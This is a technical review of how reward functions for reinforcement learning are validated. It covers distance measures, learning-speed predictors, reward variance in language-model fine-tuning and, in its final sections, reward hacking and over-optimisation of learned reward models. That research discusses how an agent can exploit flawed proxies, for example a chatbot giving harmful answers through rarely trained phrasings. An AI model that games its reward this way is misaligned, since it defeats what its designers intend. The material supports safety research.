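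Both the agreement and the reversal should be read cautiously, because the paper calculated TAC on trajectories encountered during training, and each method's agent produces its own. If the scores come from different sets of trajectories, they aren't directly comparable. An agent that runs well for most of its training produces many trajectories of similar quality, which are hard to rank, and this could have lowered R4's score. It is also possible that R4's reward guided the cheetah better even though it ranked trajectories worse. Scoring all five rewards on one shared set of trajectories would help distinguish these explanations.

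### Ladders of known quality

Training agents takes time, so some researchers instead construct rewards that range from good to bad and check whether a measure ranks them correctly. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, a simulated arm that has to move its tip to a target. They used samples and L2 norms to estimate how far four other rewards were from the true one.

| Reward function | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
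|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| Second, less valuable target added | small | 1.26 |
| Random | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Opposite of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the shaped reward's distance should be zero and the opposite reward's is too small. Noise would explain both errors if the noise in one standardised reward is unrelated to the noise in the other, because it would then weaken the correlation between them and move all distances towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. A distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 where the true value is 1, and a distance of 1.71 to about −0.46 where it is −1. Skalse and colleagues suggest instead that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it, but this would explain only the shaped reward's error.

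Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a similar ladder of rewards. Below the true reward and a shaped copy of it, they put a reward with a small bonus for a second goal, one with a large bonus, and one meant to carry no information. They used ten random versions of DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and the HalfCheetah runner. They reported STARC distances with a minus sign so that higher would be better, but the table gives them without it.

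| Reward function | DoorKey: STARC | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: STARC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus | 1.66 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus | 1.73 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | 1.60 | −1 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1 | −0.93 |

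Of the three measures, only PPAC gives the true reward and its shaped copy the same score and then a lower score at each later step. Wang and colleagues conclude that STARC is hard to interpret because it has no upper bound, and that, contrary to its theory, it does not treat the shaped copy as equivalent to the true reward.

The first is a mistake. STARC divides each canonical reward by its norm, so both have length 1. If the last step uses the same norm to measure the distance between them, that distance is at most 1 + 1 = 2. A different norm changes the upper bound, but there always is one in a finite environment. All ten distances in the table are below 2.

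The second conclusion is wrong about the cause. Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact STARC distance between a reward and its shaped copy is zero, so 1.32 and 0.67 must be estimation errors, like the 0.90 they had already published for Reacher. The complaint still matters in practice, because a designer has only the estimate in a large or continuous task. In HalfCheetah, the estimates put the shaped copy further from the true reward than the reward with a small bonus, although Skalse and colleagues had argued that inflated distances are not a fundamental problem if one only wants to rank rewards.

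TAC's perfect scores also depend on the trajectories used. Wang and colleagues took them all from two policies, a fully trained agent and a half-trained version of it, so any reward that ranks the better agent's trajectories above the other's gets a 1. If neither agent went after the second goal, the data could not reveal the bonus. This is why *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends a more varied mix of agents. PPAC had the same data but generated the missing policies itself, so the comparison shows that it gets more out of a poor dataset, but not how TAC would do with a better one.

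PPAC's scores depend a good deal on which policies it uses to fill the gap. When Wang and colleagues replaced its graded series of policies with copies of the expert that made more and more random errors, the true reward's score in DoorKey fell to 0.83, below the 0.91 for a shaped version of the same reward. When they used checkpoints from adversarial imitation learning instead, the top three rewards in HalfCheetah all scored 0.98.

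The results for the lowest-quality rewards are also odd. A reward with no information should get a coefficient of around zero, but the constant reward in DoorKey and the random reward in HalfCheetah both score close to −1. If the constant reward is positive and stops when the agent reaches the goal, it favours slower agents, which collect more of it. The random reward apparently happened to favour the worse policies. Both therefore behave like reversed rewards, which are easier to detect than uninformative ones.

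Finally, the order of the ladder is an assumption, since Wang and colleagues do not report training agents on the five rewards to confirm it. The size of a bonus can be a poor guide to its effect, as with the small doorway bonus in Devidze's maze.

### Use by people

A score that predicts returns might still not help the person designing the reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested TAC on 11 people who had all done research in reinforcement learning. They worked on the Hungry-Thirsty task that Booth and colleagues used, and each played an engineer trying to satisfy an expert. They received the expert's preferences as a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. In each round, they saw two reward functions and picked the one they thought matched the ranking better.

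Participants did four rounds with only the reward functions, four with each function's TAC as well, and four with TAC and a chart comparing the rankings. To decide which choice was right, the researchers trained 540 agents on every reward function, using three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds. This is a far better standard than using a single algorithm, because the algorithms agreed so little in Booth and colleagues' study.

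| | Reward only | With TAC | With TAC and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct choices | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time (seconds) | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Guessing would give 0.5, and more than half the participants did no better than that without TAC. Three participants made no mistakes even without it. The improvements in correct choices and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which somebody would have to do in a real project.

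The choice of reward functions partly explains the size of the effect. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function ended with an average score below 2, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. An optimal policy scores about 96. The remaining pair was closer, at 39 and 31. So participants mostly had to distinguish a reward function that sometimes works from one that almost never does. TAC made that much easier, but the study provides little evidence about whether it helps people choose between two reasonable candidates.

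The researchers also ranked the 12 trajectories themselves, by the number of steps the agent spent not hungry, rather than asking a real expert. They then used the same number to decide which reward function was better, so the participants who saw TAC were seeing a score based on the measure used to judge their choices. This is a sensible first test, because if TAC didn't help under these conditions, it would be unlikely to help under worse ones. But a real expert would make mistakes and care about things the task's score leaves out, and the paper warns that a ranking that doesn't reflect what the person wants could misguide the design.

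### A protocol for validation

These experiments each do something well, and a stronger test could combine their best features. A group that wanted to validate a measure might proceed like this:

1. **Fix the criteria.** Before training any agents, the group writes down the version of the measure, including the norms, the coverage distribution and the number of samples. It also writes down what would count as failure. If it wants to try many versions, as Skalse and colleagues did with 223, it picks the winner on one set of environments and reports the result on another.

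2. **Set traps.** The candidates should include several decent rewards of similar quality as well as obviously good and bad ones. A separate team adds deceptive rewards and keeps their design secret. Some would resemble Mirage, others the parcel robot's proxy P, which is harmless until the best action becomes unavailable. The team also adds correct rewards in heavy disguise, with strong shaping, to see whether the measure wrongly rejects them.

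3. **Measure the estimation error.** The simplest check is to score the true reward against many randomly shaped copies of itself. Any distance above zero is error, and differences between candidates that are no bigger than the variation among the copies mean little. For TAC, the group can draw several sets of trajectories and compare the scores. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories had a correlation with scores from 1,200 that varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With 100 trajectories this fell to about 0.01.

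4. **Change the environment.** The group calculates the scores in one environment and trains new agents in others, with walls moved, actions removed or moves that sometimes fail. For a measure that uses the transition rule, it should report the result both with the old rule and with the new one.

5. **Train with several algorithms.** The group then compares the measure's ranking of the rewards with the ranking by true return, separately for each algorithm.

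A measure that ignores the learner gives a single ranking of rewards, so it can't fully match two algorithms that rank them differently. If the two algorithms' rankings have a Kendall's τ of t, any single ranking must contradict one of them on every pair of rewards they disagree about, so its average τ with the two can be at most (1 + t)/2. Most of the algorithms in Booth and colleagues' study agreed with each other with a τ of about 0.1 or less, which puts the ceiling at roughly 0.55. Although 0.5 looks poor on its own, a measure that reached it there would be close to the best possible for one that ignores the learner.

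### The missing true reward

The protocol requires a true reward, but people who have one don't need the measure. All the standards in this section come from tasks where a formula defines success. These tasks may be easier than real ones in the ways that matter, because their designers know what to look for and the true reward is usually simple enough for a reward model to imitate.

Using human judgments as the standard has problems too. TAC measures agreement with human rankings, so showing that it agrees with them would prove nothing. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports a small study in which eight participants rated clips of simulated robots on scales of their own choosing, with 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same return. The paper takes this as a sign that people notice things the task's reward leaves out, but some of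 the differences could equally be inconsistency, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell. The paper also cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning rewards from preferences, in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on anyone but their authors.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* tested reward distances without needing a true reward. It inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, then used the distances between them to identify which agent each one came from. This works even in complicated domains such as the strategy game StarCraft II, because the experimenter knows which agent produced the behaviour. The paper's own distance, SRRD, did better than EPIC and DARD. The test shows that a distance responds to real differences in behaviour, but a distance could match every reward to the right agent without showing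 which agent has the better reward.

Another option is to use outcomes that people can measure afterwards but can't easily write as a reward for each step, such as accident rates. A group could score several driving rewards in advance, train an agent on each in a simulator, and then compare the scores with crash rates over a very long simulated distance, provided the crash rates played no part in the scores. Crash rates cover only one of the things people want from a car.

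For the rest, researchers have to validate the measures by extrapolating from toy tasks. They could check how risky this is by repeating the same test in environments with 32 states, then a few thousand, then a continuous simulator, and seeing how quickly the agreement between score and return declines. STARC's results hint at the answer. Its correlation with regret was 0.86 where the computer could list every state, and its error was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2 for an arm with two joints.

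## Does the reward help the agent learn?

Two reward functions can be at distance zero from each other even though an agent learns much faster from one than from the other. When Devidze trained agents in the four-room maze, the agents needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the maximum score with the goal-only reward, but only 15 with an equivalent reward that had well-chosen shaping.

A measure of learning speed has to use some information about the learner, such as how far ahead it looks or which actions it already tends to choose.

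### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto put the problem in a general form in 2009. The designers care about a true score, and an agent with limited time, memory or foresight trains on some reward function R. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that produces the agent with the highest true score:

R* = argmax_R E[true score of the agent trained on R]

R* doesn't have to equal the true reward or be equivalent to it. An agent that always found the best policy for its reward could do no better than to train on the true reward, but an agent that doesn't always find it might do better with a different reward. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues extended this idea to agents that adjust the parameters of their own reward as they learn.

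The parcel robot can illustrate this. Suppose it starts by handing the parcel to the customer (A) 1% of the time, and leaves it with the neighbour (B) or drops it in the road (C) 49.5% of the time each. It learns by policy gradient, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01. Its true return then develops as follows:

| Updates | Trained on the true reward | Trained on Q | Trained on P |
|---|---|---|---|
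| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1,500 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 200,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The true reward first draws the robot to the neighbour, an effect that Shang and colleagues proved can cause an arbitrarily long delay. The customer's share drops to about 0.2%, and the robot needs around 150,000 updates before it hands over half its parcels. With Q, it needs about 7,000.

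The best of the three rewards therefore depends on how long the robot trains. The true reward is best for 1,500 updates and Q is best for 10,000, but by 200,000 the choice no longer matters. P eventually leads to the right behaviour too, but only after a long period in which the robot drops almost everything in the road.

Booth and colleagues in effect used brute force on the optimal reward problem in the Hungry-Thirsty task, applying the rollout method to every candidate reward. The measures below are meant to predict learning speed from quantities that take less computation.

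### How far ahead must the agent look?

Devidze measures how soon a reward reveals the right move. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the optimal policy π* for h more steps. The h-step optimality gap of a wrong action is

δ_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, π*(s)) − Q_h(s, a)

With h = 0, this compares only the immediate rewards. With h = ∞, it is the full cost of the mistake.

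The 12-move route through the maze has a return of about 5.40. If the agent's first move is in the wrong direction, it needs 14 moves and its return falls to 4.88, so the full gap is about 0.53. But under the goal-only reward, an agent that looks fewer than 12 steps ahead finds no reward whichever way it moves first, so the gap it can detect is zero.

Now shape the reward, using as the potential the optimal value V*(s), which is the best return the agent can get from each state:

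R'(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V*(s')] − V*(s)

The first two terms add up to the return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. Subtracting V*(s) therefore leaves 0 for a best action and a negative number for any other. In the example, the right move gets an immediate reward of 0 and the wrong move gets -0.53. Every later step of the optimal policy also gets 0, so the gap between the two moves is 0.53 at every horizon. An agent can therefore behave optimally by picking the action with the highest immediate reward.

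Devidze's informativeness score compares the gap at several horizons with the full gap under the original reward, and penalises any shortfall. The maximum is 0. For the maze, the score averages over the cells and over horizons of 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. Devidze scored eight reward functions and trained Q-learning agents on each:

| Reward function | Informativeness | Episodes to 95% of the maximum |
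|---|---|---|
| Goal only | −0.156 | 20,570 |
| Hand-made bonuses at five cells | −0.112 | never |
| Same five cells, optimised rewards | −0.107 | 14,252 |
| Three automatically chosen cells | −0.084 | 1,514 |
| Shaping based on the hand-made reward | −0.080 | 146 |
| Five automatically chosen cells | −0.071 | 822 |
| Optimised rewards at every cell | 0 | 90 |
| Shaping by the optimal values | 0 | 15 |

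The score ranks the seven rewards that agents could learn from by learning time with only one pair in the wrong order, but it ties two rewards whose learning times differ by a factor of six. The automatic method placed rewards at doorways between rooms without being given any information about their importance. When it placed rewards at five cells besides the goal, learning time fell by a factor of 25.

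The hand-made bonuses are more informative than the goal-only reward, but they lead to worse behaviour, as described earlier. Informativeness is therefore useful only alongside a check that the reward specifies the right policy. Devidze's method imposes this check as a separate constraint.

The score also requires the optimal policy, and a designer who has that policy could simply give it to the agent. Devidze's main motivation, however, is that a teacher who knows the solution may want to design rewards for a learner, such as a student playing an educational game. For large tasks, Devidze solves a simplified version and transfers the resulting reward to the full task.

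### Taking the learner's policy into account

That score treats all learners alike. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, make it depend on what the learner currently does. They start from a one-update version of the optimal reward problem: let the learner update its policy once using the candidate reward, and measure how well the new policy does by the true reward. To avoid running the update, they work out its approximate effect for a simple policy-gradient learner. For a task with a single choice, the result reduces to

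I = Σ π(a)² × (R(a) − average R) × (r(a) − average r)

Here R is the true reward, r is the candidate, and both averages are over the actions the learner currently takes. An action contributes positively if it is above average under both rewards or below average under both. Because the probability is squared, actions the learner rarely takes count for very little.

For the parcel robot, I is the initial rate of change of the true return. It is 0.044 for the true reward, 0.0008 for Q and −0.044 for P. These values correctly predict the first 1,500 updates, including the harm done by P. But I ranks Q far below the true reward, although Q gets the robot to the customer about 20 times sooner. Because I is based on one update, it cannot account for the robot later getting stuck with the neighbour.

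Devidze and colleagues partly address this by redesigning the reward as the learner changes. In a maze like the one above, and in a corridor where the agent must first fetch a key, agents learned considerably faster from these changing rewards than from fixed ones. The advantage was greater for a mixed group of learners, some of which started with bad habits such as choosing the wrong move at a doorway half the time. The researchers caution that changing the reward during training could make learning unstable. The teacher still needs a good target policy, so the method doesn't help with tasks that nobody can solve yet.

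### Action gaps

A simpler idea is to make the best action clearly better than the second best. The difference between their values is called the action gap. Researchers commonly believe that a large gap helps because small errors in the agent's value estimates are then less likely to change which action looks best.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) first measured how much learning speed varies among rewards that specify the same behaviour. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit. Only 5,000 (0.05%) made the intended policy optimal. They ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted how often the agent's preferred move was the right one. The counts differed widely among these 5,000 rewards.

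They then designed rewards to have a large action gap and a low "subjective discount", which is roughly the smallest discount factor at which the reward still makes the intended policy optimal. When it is low, an agent can find the right policy without giving much weight to the distant future. Agents reliably learned fast from rewards with a low subjective discount, though the best results came at an intermediate value rather than the lowest. In a test of 100,000 steps, a reward designed this way led to 88,364 correct choices, compared with 83,666 for the grid's usual reward.

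In their chain of 60 states, the agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right end, with γ = 0.95. The action gap, which is the return lost by one wrong move, is smallest at the start, where moving left wastes one step. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the gap there is 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024. If the reward is instead −1 for every step, the gap is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. Agents learned much faster with the step penalty, as the larger gap would suggest.

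But the gap can't be the reason. The two rewards are equivalent, because shaping turns the reward of 1 at the goal into a penalty of 0.05 per step, and multiplying by 20 turns that into a penalty of 1. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap, and the whole twentyfold increase comes from the multiplication. But if a Q-learning agent's estimates all start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 20 just multiplies its estimates by 20, and it chooses the same actions as before.

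The shaping matters here because it affects exploration. With the goal-only reward, the agent wanders at random until it happens to reach the goal. With a step penalty, every action it tries soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried, which leads it to explore. Koenig and Simmons argued in 1993 that under the goal-only reward, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states, while under the penalty it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

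Extra rewards for reaching subgoals do not always help an agent learn. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the chain and gave a penalty of 0.7 for reaching one, instead of the usual 1. Agents learned more slowly than with no subgoals. They learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. *Tiered Reward* (2022) similarly reports that, on small tasks, agents learned faster from rewards arranged in tiers than from a plain step penalty, and that adding tiers could speed up learning further.

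### What random policies can reveal

Informativeness and action gaps both require knowledge of the right behaviour. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, try to predict how easily agents can learn a task by running policies that have had no training at all. They fill a policy network with random parameters, run it for several episodes, record the total rewards, and repeat this with many other random networks. They then calculate

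PIC = H(R) − E[H(R | θ)]

R is the total reward of an episode, θ is the network's parameters, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term is large if different policies get different rewards, and the second is small if each policy gets much the same reward every time. PIC is high when both hold, because an agent's reward then depends heavily on its policy and little on luck. This makes it easy to tell a better policy from a worse one in a few trials.

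If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, and one random policy in a thousand always finds the exit while the others never do, PIC is only about 0.01 bits. If the policies were instead split evenly among eight reward ranges, and each policy's reward always stayed in its own range, PIC would be 3 bits.

A variant called POIC replaces the total reward with a yes-or-no variable for success, which is more likely to be "yes" the closer an episode's reward is to the maximum. Furuta and colleagues compared both measures with the scores that a range of learning algorithms reached on standard benchmark tasks. The two measures, and POIC in particular, correlated better with these scores than several alternatives. Furuta and colleagues also used the measures to tune reward shaping without full training runs.

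PIC has two gaps as a measure of reward quality. It doesn't depend on the true reward, so a reward and its opposite have the same PIC. It can also miss the effect of shaping. Without discounting, shaping leaves PIC unchanged if all episodes start in the same state and end in a state with potential zero. Shaping raises PIC only if a time limit cuts episodes short, so that random policies end in states with different potentials.

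### Reward variance

For language models, the reward model usually scores a complete answer, so the task amounts to a single choice, as it does for the parcel robot. Shaping then only adds the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt, which does not change the policy gradient. Learning speed depends instead on how the scores differ among the answers the language model is likely to give.

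Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance:

Var = E[(r(y) − average r)²]

The variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the current policy. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so it is meaningful only after the rewards are put on a common scale.

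Take the parcel robot that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495. Under the true reward, the average is 0.307 and the variance is

0.01 × 0.693² + 0.495 × 0.293² + 0.495 × 0.307² ≈ 0.094

Under Q, the average is about 0.015 and the variance is about 0.0098, almost ten times lower, even though Q ranks the three actions perfectly. The robot almost always chooses between the neighbour and the road, and Q gives those two nearly the same value.

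Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes learning slow. The time a policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the maximum answer length, the network, and the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

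The proof begins with the gradient, which determines how far each update moves the policy. Each answer's contribution to the gradient is weighted by its probability and by how far its reward is from the average. A cube root can arise when we split the answers by whether their rewards are within some threshold c of the average. Those within c contribute at most an amount proportional to c. The rest have a total probability of at most Var/c², where Var is the variance of the reward, so their contribution is at most proportional to that. The two limits are equal when c is the cube root of the variance, so the gradient can't be much larger than that cube root.

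Razin and colleagues show that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient does not grow quickly once training begins. The policy therefore starts in a wide, nearly flat region and takes a long time to leave it.

Because of the cube root, the minimum time rises slowly as variance falls. The lower variance of Q raises it by a factor of only about 2.1, and a tenfold increase would require a thousandfold drop in variance. The bound is also only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. P swaps the values of B and C, which the robot is equally likely to choose at the start, so P has the same variance as the true reward. Yet training on P lowers the true return.

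Variance also doesn't show which differences produce it. About 95% of the true reward's variance comes from the neighbour and the road, whereas 99% of Q's comes from the customer. This is why the robot improves faster at first with the true reward but finds the best action much sooner with Q.

### Accurate but slow

Adding a fourth option that the robot never takes, such as throwing the parcel in a river, gives a clearer case of an accurate reward that makes learning slow. A reward function that gives 1 for the customer, 0.99 for the neighbour, 0.98 for the road and 0 for the river ranks all four correctly and covers the full range from 0 to 1, but its variance is only 0.000027. The robot's true return initially rises about 60 times more slowly than with the true reward, and the robot would need millions of updates to learn to hand over most of its parcels.

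Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes learning arbitrarily slow and a very inaccurate one that makes it fast. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model might rank as few as 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Learning is still fast because the model gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others, so the policy moves straight towards that answer and errors in ranking the rest have little effect.

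These are extreme constructions, and the paper doesn't argue that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models allow fast learning and others don't. Accuracy matters more for some uses than for others. If a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the ranking of the answers matters, and no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

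### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers rather than from a public dataset. They made a sixth from the true reward by reducing the differences between the answers' scores while keeping their ranking the same. They put all the rewards on the same scale.

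| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

They then trained Pythia on each reward. After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the rise in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on Pythia's answers and −0.51 when measured on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the rise in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.94.

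The correlations come from just six reward models, and the flattened one strongly affects them. It was built to be accurate and slow, so it contributes much of the negative correlation for accuracy. Accuracy on Pythia's own answers ranks the five ordinary reward models in the same order as variance does, so those five can't show which property matters. The paper notes that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement.

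A comparison with the unflattened true reward is more convincing, since nobody designed that reward to slow learning. For the first couple of passes, Pythia's true reward rose faster when Pythia trained on one of the imperfect reward models than when it trained on the true reward. With longer training, the advantage of the imperfect models faded, and the true reward could start to fall.

Multiplying the rewards by a constant raises their variance, but it made no difference to these trends in preliminary experiments. When the variance is low, the gradient the algorithm estimates from a sample of answers may be mostly noise, and scaling up the reward scales up the noise too. It remains an open question how to train reward models that separate likely answers better without making them less accurate.

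### Different starting policies

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so which of two rewards has the higher variance can change with the starting policy. If the parcel robot already hands over half its parcels and splits the rest evenly between the neighbour and the road, the variance of Q is 0.25 and that of the true reward is 0.17. For the robot that rarely visits the customer, the true reward has the higher variance.

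Razin and colleagues prove that which reward model is better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and one reward model gives a high reward to only the first of them, while another gives a high reward to only the second. A policy that sometimes gives the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives the second answer but almost never the first, even if both policies start with the same expected true reward.

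Experiments tested this with four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and several Pythia and Llama language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Which reward model improved the true reward most depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it didn't produce the best results by the true reward because it was inaccurate. So a designer has to check both variance and accuracy, preferably on answers from the language model that will be trained.

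Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a reward's effect depends on the model being trained. They trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams, and compared 48 training configurations. The reward came from automatic quality scores, which need no human judgements. A penalty for invalid diagrams was essential for Qwen 2.5 14B but had no measurable effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Giving extra weight to one aspect of quality did not improve that aspect, and sometimes the model ended up producing only a narrow range of poor diagrams.

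Rombach and colleagues attribute the penalty's effect to diversity rather than reward variance, because the penalty made Qwen less likely to settle on a single template. Their results support the conclusion that the best reward depends on the model, but they don't show that variance is the reason.

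## Does a good score still hold when the agent optimises hard?

Training moves an agent away from the data researchers used to score its reward model and towards whatever the reward model rates highest, which may rarely occur in that data.

Suppose the parcel robot's data come from a policy that hands the parcel to the customer (A) 50% of the time, leaves it with the neighbour (B) 49.9% of the time, and drops it in the road (C) 0.1% of the time. A reward model, Z, learns the correct rewards for A and B but gives C a reward of 2 instead of 0. Its average error on the data is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.95. But a robot that maximises Z drops every parcel in the road and gets the lowest possible true reward. Z has the same kind of flaw as Mirage, the reward function with a remote false goal.

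### Low error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an error-regret mismatch, in which the reward model has a low average error on the data but the policy that is optimal for it has high regret. The paper measures error as a share of the range of true rewards, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For a given error ε and regret L, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L.

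If the data give some weight to every combination of state and action, a small enough error always makes them safe. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L

where D_min is the weight of the rarest combination. The robot makes a single choice, so γ is 0, and D_min is 0.001. An average error below about 0.0007 therefore rules out C. The exact limit is 0.001, because a reward model has to overrate C by 1 before C draws level with A.

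The condition is much harder to meet in larger tasks. In the four-room maze, keeping the regret below 10% would require an average error of about 0.00001 of the reward range, even with equal weight on all 196 combinations of cell and move and ignoring the random moves. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest has almost no weight.

For any fixed error, there are also data distributions that allow high regret. If the state-action pairs that a bad policy visits have a total weight in the data of less than the permitted error ε, a reward model can overrate them all and still pass the test. Sometimes every data distribution has this problem. If ε is 0.002 and there are 500 bad policies with no state-action pairs in common, at least one policy gets a weight of no more than 0.002, because the weights can't add up to more than 1. Fluri's example is a chatbot that should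 refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many languages and styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will hardly cover some of them.

These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

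### What a penalty for change can repair

Developers of language models usually limit the problem by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence between the two. For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

The reference policy is the one that produced the robot's data, and its true return is 0.80. If the robot trains on Z with λ = 1, it chooses C 0.3% of the time and its return rises to 0.84. With λ = 0.1, it chooses C 98% of the time and its return falls to 0.02.

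Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error guarantees an improvement on the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best one under the true reward with the penalty included. But for any fixed error and penalty, unsafe data distributions still exist. Suppose C occurs once in a million deliveries and the reward model gives it a reward of 20. The average error is 0.00002, a hundredth of what it was, yet with λ = 1 the robot chooses C more than 99% of the time. Making C a thousand times rarer divides its weight in the average error by a thousand, but only doubles the KL divergence of a robot that always chooses it, from 6.9 to 13.8.

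How well the penalty works also depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, where very large ones are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the optimal policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy.

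For example, suppose errors greater than x occur with probability 1/x², so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand gains at least 1,000 in average proxy reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

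### Proxies that no agent can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines what makes a proxy safe however hard the agent optimises it. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

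Suppose a proxy gives the parcel robot 1 for delivering to the customer and 0 for anything else. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must always make the same choice, because it never ranks a worse choice above a better one, although it scores the neighbour and the road equally. It becomes hackable if the robot may choose at random because, like Q, it misranks random policies. For example, a robot that gives the customer one parcel in a hundred and drops the rest in the road scores higher than one that always goes to the neighbour.

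The same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The geometry is the same as for STARC. If the two rewards increase in different directions, then from any point in the interior of the set of policies, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Excluding policies that score badly under the proxy or restricting the agent to nearly deterministic ones doesn't help, because both of the resulting sets still contain such interior points.

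Finite sets of policies are an exception, because any such set with at least two policies that behave differently allows unhackable proxies that are neither equivalent to the true reward nor constant. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Along the way, the changing reward must reach a point where it ties two policies but has not yet reversed any pair.

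Even then, designers can easily choose a hackable reward. For a household robot that should clean three equally important rooms, a reward for cleaning any two of them is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The exception is also of limited use in training, because a neural network's action probabilities usually change continuously.

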